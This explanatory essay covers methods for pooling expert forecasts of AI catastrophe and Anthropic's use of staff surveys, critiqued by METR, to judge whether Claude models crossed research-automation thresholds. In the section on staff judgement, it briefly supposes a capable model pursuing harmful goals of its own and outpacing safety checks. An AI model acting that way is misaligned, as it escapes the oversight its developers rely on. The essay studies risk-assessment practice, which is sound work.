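If the errors of the 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey had a correlation of 0.1, their answers would be worth about ten independent ones. Surveying 2,778 people instead of 100 would have added the equivalent of less than one independent answer. If the correlation is r, the answers of any number of respondents are worth at most 1/r independent ones.

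The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration. To measure the correlation, researchers would need the true answers to many similar questions, and nobody has those for AI catastrophes. They can't estimate it from the spread of the answers either, because an error that everyone shares doesn't change the spread. The formula also assumes the same correlation for every pair of people, but colleagues probably share more errors than strangers do.

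Researchers' judgements are likely to be somewhat correlated, because researchers read the same papers, go to the same conferences and hear the same well-known people speak. They also answer the same question, so its wording can push them all the same way. And they can all fail to foresee the same event, as when the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

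Survey organisers can learn more by finding people with different sources of information than by finding more people. If 25 experts from one research community have errors correlated at 0.3, their answers are about as informative as three independent ones. Five experts from each of five communities would be about as informative as eleven independent experts, if errors were correlated at 0.3 within each community and uncorrelated between communities.

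For finding out what AI researchers think, each of the 2,778 answers still counts, because a shared mistake is part of what they think.

### Cooke's classical model

The three rules above weight all experts equally, whereas Roger Cooke's classical model weights them by their results on test questions. Cooke (2016) sets out the procedure in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

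The test questions, called seed questions, come from the experts' own field. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw minced beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true number has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.

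These values divide the possible answers into four bands, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers in them. The analyst measures the departure from this pattern with the statistic

2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, p is the stated probability of a band, s is the share of true answers that fell in it, and the sum covers the four bands. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart at least this far by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

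The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes an interval wide enough to hold every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by, say, 10 per cent at each end. If r is the share of that interval that a band covers, the expert's score for the question is

Σ p ln(p / r)

and the analyst averages this over all the questions. Someone who spreads their probability evenly across the whole interval scores zero.

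The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. In the example below, the interval runs from 0 to 100 for every question. Nina's three values are 20, 50 and 80, and Omar's are 40, 50 and 60.

| | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each band | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.00014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Weight | 0.14 | 0.00016 |

Omar's ranges are much narrower than Nina's, but half of the true answers fell outside them, so Nina gets almost 900 times his weight. Cooke intends calibration to outweigh information in this way. Calibration scores in a panel often differ by several orders of magnitude and information scores by much less, so information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

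Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Without a cut-off, the weights would not be a proper scoring rule in the long run, so experts might gain by misstating their beliefs. The theory doesn't determine the cut-off. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits Simon French with the usual solution, which is to try different cut-offs, score each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the best. This often removes experts with good scores. Some analysts prefer a cut-off low enough to keep everybody.

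Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions for the question that matters. Averaging the ends of their ranges instead can give badly wrong results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

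### Whether the weights work

Analysts rarely learn the true answers to the questions they care about, so researchers test the model on the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to compare the weighted combination with an equal-weight one. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, setting the weights on 80 per cent of the questions each time. The performance weights did better in 26 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the performance weights did better in 42.

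Performance weights give narrower ranges than equal weights but do not improve calibration. On questions not used to fit the weights, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both scores are respectable, and for many engineering problems a much narrower range is worth a small loss of calibration. Someone assessing AI risk may prefer the wider range from equal weights, since the danger is often that experts have left too little room for surprises.

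Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, a thousand times per study, to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95 per cent of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5 per cent level, which is a good reason not to assume that credentials bring this skill.

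Critics have questioned the comparisons. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. The performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out luck. Cooke replied with a test that used each half of the seed questions to set the weights for predicting the other half. The performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons.

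Colson and Cooke argue that Clemen's method is biased because removing a question also removes the evidence against any expert who got it wrong. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads and another gives it 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32 per cent. The objection seems right, but other researchers who removed one question at a time also got mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies and no significant difference across 40.

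*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises early comparisons for judging the combinations by the same formula that produced the weights, and on the same questions. Splitting the questions addresses the second criticism but not the first, because the comparison that gave 26 wins out of 33 also used the product of calibration and information. A large analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues provides some evidence from a different measure, distance from the truth. The weighted combination's median was closer than the equal-weight combination's in 74 per cent of predictions.

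The calibration score also treats the seed questions as independent, which they often are not. Analysts may ask about the same indicator in several regions, and one unexpected event can then make a good expert wrong about all of them. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), a test meant to reject 5 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68 per cent. Calleo estimates that in three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

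Even experts with high weights can share an error about the target question, and the model cannot correct that error if the seed questions did not reveal it.

### Seed questions for an AI catastrophe

Cooke and colleagues suggest starting from an experiment that would answer the main question if anyone could run it. Thinking about it often brings to mind similar measurements that somebody has made but not published. For AI risk, possible seed questions include:

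- **Scores on AI tests due in the next few months.** These resolve quickly, but they depend on the same few new models, so 20 of them may be worth far fewer.
- **Unpublished experiments.** A laboratory might know how many of 50 novices completed a difficult procedure with a model's help. Questions like this test whether experts can judge how much AI helps an attacker.
- **Unpublished figures on attacks.** A police force might know how many ransomware attacks companies reported last quarter. Touzet and colleagues warn that data are often missing even for risks as they were before AI.
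- **Government responses to past accidents.** An analyst could ask how many months passed between an industrial disaster and the first new law. This bears on whether society would react in time, though experts may remember the answers, and AI may not resemble the industries involved.

Analysts could use seed questions to weight experts' estimates for one step of an attack, such as the success rate of phishing emails written with AI. A security specialist's skill on these questions would plausibly carry over to a step that closely resembles them.

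Seed questions seem much harder to use for weighting estimates of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of forecaster G showed that someone can do well on ordinary questions and still be very wrong about very rare events, and 20 seed questions would hardly ever involve any. The questions would also have to cover every important part of the problem, including how people would respond to AI systems that don't exist yet.

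Existing surveys can't easily supply the weights either, because AI Impacts did not give its respondents a test of this kind. Cooke and colleagues say that expert surveys should be "sharply distinguished" from structured expert judgement, and they discourage quantifying uncertainty by mailing a questionnaire to a large group.

An organiser without good seed questions can also leave the answers uncombined. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that widely varying judgements may reflect different schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to work out separately what follows from each. For the government with the 10 per cent threshold, two of the five experts' estimates would call for action and three would not. A minister learns more from that split than from a single figure of 15.2 or 4.0 per cent, and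 can then ask what the two know or assume that the three don't.

### Three numbers instead of one

Every method described so far starts from a probability for each answer. In the May 2026 CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes.

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. One in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star, because one of the three visible sides has one. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 the *belief* in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and the 4/6 its *plausibility*, meaning what remains after subtracting the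 evidence against it from 1.

For an AI catastrophe, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the star, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other quantities follow from them:

- belief = C
- plausibility = C + I
- probability = C / (C + N)

Very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and considers a catastrophe fairly unlikely. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, so the plausibility of a catastrophe is 99.7 per cent. Both triplets give a probability of 25 per cent, so a survey that asked only for a probability would record the same answer from both experts.

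Lohn also shows that the sceptical and worried groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could, in principle, have had equally strong evidence for catastrophe. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.1 and 25 per cent, although C, the evidence for catastrophe, is the same in both. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked them questions that would test this.

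The formula for probability ignores I and uses only the ratio of C to N, but an analyst could instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] would still give 25 per cent, while [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give almost 50 per cent.

### Combining two triplets

Lohn works through a case in which expert A is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20 per cent certain. Suppose the rest of each expert's certainty is evidence against catastrophe, so the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies the parts that agree and the parts that conflict:

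- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- in conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst removes the conflict and divides the other numbers by 0.71 so they add up to 1, which gives about [0.042, 0.958, 0].

If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance instead, the two judgements do not conflict. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, and the other 0.32 supports catastrophe.

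| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

The same two figures, 15 and 20 per cent, can lead to a belief of 3 or 32 per cent, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming.

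The 4.2 per cent figure also depends on an unstated starting probability. Bayes' theorem gives this result if catastrophe was as likely as not before either expert spoke, so that estimates of 15 and 20 per cent both count as evidence against it. If both experts had started from 1 per cent and moved up on separate evidence, their estimates would count as evidence for catastrophe, and combining them would give a probability of about 81 per cent.

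Both rules treat the experts as independent. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles. For an ordinary probability, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds when everyone has equal weight. Logarithmic pooling gives a result between the two experts' answers instead of counting the shared articles twice.

### Decisions under ignorance

One objection is that a minister given a triplet still has to decide whether to act, and needs a weight for each outcome to compare the harm of acting needlessly with the harm of failing to act. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the belief is 0.1 per cent and the plausibility is 99.7 per cent. Planning for the plausibility would mean treating almost any unfamiliar technology as a near-certain disaster, while relying on the belief would mean ignoring dangers that nobody has studied. Any compromise requires deciding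 how much the ignorance should count, and the minister would then be using the result as a probability.

Lohn replies that policymakers should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but should also ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is. Lohn doesn't claim that answers to the two added questions will be more accurate, and thinks officials should be as sceptical of them as of any other expert opinion about AI catastrophes. The added questions are meant to make clear what the experts do and don't know.

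This reply works best when the minister can wait or take a step that is easy to reverse. If an expert's triplet is [0.25, 0.75, 0], more research would add nothing, and the minister may as well weigh the options now using 25 per cent. If it is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the 25 per cent could easily change, since raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 would move it to 40 per cent. The minister then has good reason to pay for research and to avoid commitments that are hard to undo, such as allowing a company to publish a model's weights.

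## Staff judgement as evidence that a model is safe

AI companies face decisions under this kind of ignorance whenever they finish a new model, and Anthropic has relied partly on its employees to make them. In February 2026, it needed to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of a junior AI researcher. It could no longer tell from automated tests, so it asked 16 members of its technical staff.

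Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required extra precautions for any model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. It did so because such a model might speed up AI development so much that safety checks couldn't keep up, and would have many opportunities to pursue harmful goals if it had them.

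### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic had set scores on its research tests below which it could rule the ability out. Its *System Card* (2026), released with Opus 4.6, reports that the model exceeded most of them. One test involved making a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), more than twice its result with the standard scaffold.

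Anthropic then asked the 16 employees whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Answering yes meant putting the probability above 50 per cent. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could. They thought the model was bad at managing week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities and at understanding the company's priorities. Some commented that it had enough "raw power" for the job but missed simple solutions and lost track of large codebases.

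The same people estimated that the model raised their own productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent. The median estimate was 100 per cent, which means getting twice as much done.

Anthropic's survey about the previous model, Opus 4.5, also covered fewer than 20 people. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure teams. That makes the sample more typical of the staff, but it may also include people who have spent less time finding out what the model can do.

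Anthropic said it asked staff because a model's effects on real research might be a more accurate guide than a fixed set of tasks. This is plausible, since a junior researcher's job includes much that scored tests leave out. But Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. It also wrote that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify with powerful enough scaffolding. Their view is consistent with a count of zero only if they doubted that anyone would build such scaffolding within three months.

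### What depended on the answer

The team that ran the evaluations wrote a report, and a second internal team criticised it. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and chief executive then decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and the company released the model under its existing protections.

Crossing the threshold would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had in place and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote such a report anyway. It had promised to do so after Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement. A different survey result would therefore have changed the model's classification more than the precautions, which makes this a sensible way to use weak evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, judged that the release was correct but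 that the process behind it was breaking down.

Anthropic relied more heavily on the survey in its Risk Report of the same month. The survey was the main support for the company's broader claim that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

### METR's objections

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, examined this claim in May 2026. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk was very low but finds that the survey provides little evidence for that conclusion.

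Their most serious complaint about the questionnaire is that its lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad to support a claim that something is very unlikely. All 16 people could have put the chance at 40 per cent, and Anthropic would still have reported that none of them thought the model could do the job.

METR also doubted that staff are well calibrated about AI's effect on their work, especially when they have to imagine what a model they have hardly used could do with better tools. It rated this as a significant problem too, and the small sample as a minor one. Even as a poll of opinion, a survey of 16 people is weak evidence of what staff as a whole think. If 18 per cent of all technical staff had thought the model could do the job, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that a random group of 15 included nobody who thought so.

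The survey's wording may have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and a label above the main question said that the company wanted to understand abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem, and nobody has measured its effect. Anthropic could have measured it by giving half of the staff a neutral version.

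METR raised two other objections that would stand even if the survey were perfect. It wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing anybody. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast.

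METR reached its own conclusion from other evidence. It had tested the model, Anthropic had shared private data on the model's mistakes, and the public had used the model for months with no credible report that it had automated a risky field of science. If the reviewers had seen only the original report, they would probably have rejected its conclusion.

### Five of sixteen

Anthropic arrived at the count of zero after following up with five of the 16 respondents, who had initially chosen an answer other than "unlikely". It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct its report. An accurate summary would be that 15 people gave a chance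 below 50 per cent, some of them after a follow-up, and one gave no final answer.

Whether five dissenters out of 16 are noise or a warning depends on the two rates that make up a likelihood ratio. Suppose that if a model really could do the job, each employee would have a 40 per cent chance of recognising it and saying yes. If only 5 per cent would say yes about a model that falls well short, and everyone answers independently, the likelihood ratio of five yeses and eleven noes is

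(0.40 / 0.05)⁵ × (0.60 / 0.95)¹¹ ≈ 209

in favour of the model being capable. The table varies the rate of false alarms.

| Chance of a mistaken yes about a weak model | Five yeses: how many times likelier if the model is capable | No yeses: how many times likelier if the model is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 209 | 1,560 |
| 10% | 12 | 660 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 12 |

Five yeses are a strong warning if false alarms are rare, but mean almost nothing if one employee in five would say yes about a weak model. If people misunderstood the threshold, as Anthropic says, false alarms are probably common, which makes the yeses more likely to be noise. But the question may also have confused some of the other eleven people, and Anthropic had no reason to ask them. Following up only with the people who said yes can only reduce the number of yeses. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the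 summaries it received, though it noted that people may feel more pressure in a private conversation than in a questionnaire.

Unanimity is excellent evidence of safety in the right-hand column only because the calculation assumes that staff answer independently. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something affecting all the staff, such as the survey's wording or a poor scaffold, makes everyone say no whatever the model can do. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of 16 noes then falls from 1,560 to about 5.

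A yes is also easier to check than a no. An employee who thinks the model can do the job can show a colleague the work it has done, but one who thinks it can't may just not have found the right way to use it. For example, anyone who tried Opus 4.6 on the code-speeding test with only the standard scaffold would have underestimated it. So it would have been best to ask the five who said yes for a demonstration, and to give the others the same tools.

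### How well developers judge AI's effect on their work

METR's doubts about calibration come from a trial it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). On average, the developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, which implies they thought it cut their time by roughly 20 per cent.

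The direction of this error is awkward for METR's argument, because if people tend to overrate AI, an employee who still says that a model can't replace a junior colleague is more believable. The trial does show that people can badly misjudge how long a task took, even when they have just finished it. Predicting what others could build around a model in three months is harder, and someone who overrates AI's help with familiar tasks could still underrate what it could do on its own. The trial is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of reported productivity gains, but a weaker reason to think that the employees who answered no were wrong.

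The result for speed is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI for the original group and 4 per cent less for the new one, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because AI enthusiasts increasingly refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

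AI probably does speed developers up now, but nobody has repeated the comparison between what developers believe and what a controlled trial finds using current tools. The 40-point gap may have shrunk or grown. One reader of a later Anthropic survey used the gap to cut a reported fourfold gain to perhaps 1.5-fold. That correction assumes that an error measured on 16 developers using early 2025 tools applies to a different company a year later.

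Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, about how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people take on more of them. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data and save days over building it by hand, but gain little because the project hardly needed one.

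Looking back, the respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI that month. These results are hard to reconcile, though they could both be right because they came from different people and used different measures. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

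METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, or overcorrected them, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, companies could easily improve their surveys by telling respondents how wrong earlier developers were. The sample can't show which explanation is right, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, while the response rate among its staff and their contacts was much higher.

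### From twice as productive to twelve times

Anthropic continued to poll its staff about later models, and the figures rose quickly. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a Slack poll of 130 people, who reported a productivity gain of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how the question was worded, how long people spent on it, and whether Anthropic believed the answer, since readers would need to know this to interpret the result. Redwood suggested that if Anthropic thought the poll meant little, it should say so or leave it out.

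In October 2026, Anthropic staff said in informal Slack polls, voting with emoji, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The two figures measure different things and could both be correct. Suppose half of the time needed to improve a model goes on work that staff can do 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of only

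1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

The 12 is far too high to take at face value, but dismissing it as exaggeration could mean missing a real doubling. We can't tell from the poll whether believing the figure or dismissing it is the worse mistake, because nobody asked the employees how they divide their time or how much of their extra output is useful.

### The November assessment

METR based its estimate on much more than polls. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main measurement. Scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data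 gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.

METR relied on judgement again to explain the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people now try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Most of METR's team, but not all, supported the central estimate of a doubling.

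Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A reader who distrusted 16 employees therefore has to rely on about 15 interviews and a small team of evaluators, though the evaluators have the advantage that their jobs don't depend on releasing the model. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

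The assessment also led METR to question an earlier judgement by Anthropic. The company's public report in August put the speed-up from AI in its own research at less than 2, though it called the effect significant. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly exceed that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Like the "<50%" box in February, "less than 2" was true of the central estimate but didn't show how close it was to the cutoff.

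Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. She read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company's policy covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on expected acceleration, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had seen current models do.

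In February, the company used staff judgement to conclude that a model fell short of a threshold. In November, it used a forecast to conclude that a threshold had been met. The later decision can rest on weaker evidence, because taking precautions too early usually does less harm than taking them too late, so a forecast is a reasonable basis for it. But the forecast leaves open whether the threshold had already been crossed, as Cotra thought, and outsiders can't compare it with the redacted data behind it.

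### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Employees have knowledge that outside panels lack. They use models months before the public does, know what a junior researcher's work involves, and see failures that don't appear in benchmarks. Skilled intuition requires, among other things, quick feedback. Employees get this when a model attempts a coding task, but they get no feedback on whether it could replace a colleague unless somebody tries it.

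As AI does more of the work, employees' impressions of a model come from a shrinking sample of what it does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Employees have an incentive to say that a model can't replace staff, because they depend on the company for their pay, and a finding that delays a release may hurt its income and annoy their colleagues. They also have an incentive to estimate a large productivity gain, because people who build AI may enjoy believing that it is powerful, and an impressive figure is good publicity. An employee under both pressures would report that the model makes everyone far more productive but is nowhere near replacing anyone,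 which is roughly what the February survey found. An honest employee using a very useful tool that can't work alone would give the same answers, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone was biased.

Shared culture may matter more than money. The 16 people worked at one company with the same tools and the same internal discussions about what models could do, so they could easily make the same mistake.

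Outside reviewers have incentives too. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. In November, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

### Making staff surveys more informative

Several changes would be cheap:

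- Respondents could give any probability, or at least choose an option such as "below 1 per cent", as METR recommends.
- The title and questions could be neutral, with two versions given out at random to measure any framing effect.
- Organisers could question more people, choose them at random, and report how long each had used the model and with what scaffold. For a separate survey of 132 employees, Anthropic recruited through internal channels and direct messages, which leaves room for enthusiasts to select themselves.
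- Someone who doesn't know the first answers could follow up with everyone, or with a random few, instead of only those who said yes.
- Questions about productivity could concern the value of the work rather than its speed. METR also suggests asking managers, who may judge this better than the person doing the work.
- An outside group could write the survey, collect the answers and keep names from the employer. A commenter on Redwood's article proposed that outsiders at least draft the questions, since companies may not know what to ask.

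A better survey would also measure the two rates in the table above. Staff could judge several models, including an old one that everybody agrees is too weak, without knowing which was which. The share who say yes about the old model would estimate the false alarm rate. To estimate the other rate, organisers could pick narrower tasks that a model can already do with a scaffold the respondents haven't seen, and count how many respondents predict that it can. This would have identified anyone who judged Opus 4.6 only by its standard setup.

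Companies could also compare staff estimates with records of actual work. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more code as they adopted new AI tools, though more code isn't necessarily more progress. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had a language model read logs of coding sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. It covered only seven METR employees in one month, and it probably overstates the savings because the logs leave out everything people did without AI.

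Finally, the February question had a deadline, so Anthropic could have scored the answers by checking three months later whether anyone had turned Opus 4.6 into a replacement for a junior researcher. The evidence METR cites suggests that nobody had, and that the employees who answered no were right. But someone who answers no about every model would also have been right so far, and will be until a model can do the job. Scoring employees on narrower questions, where the answer is sometimes yes, would show sooner which of them can tell when a model can do a task and when it can't.
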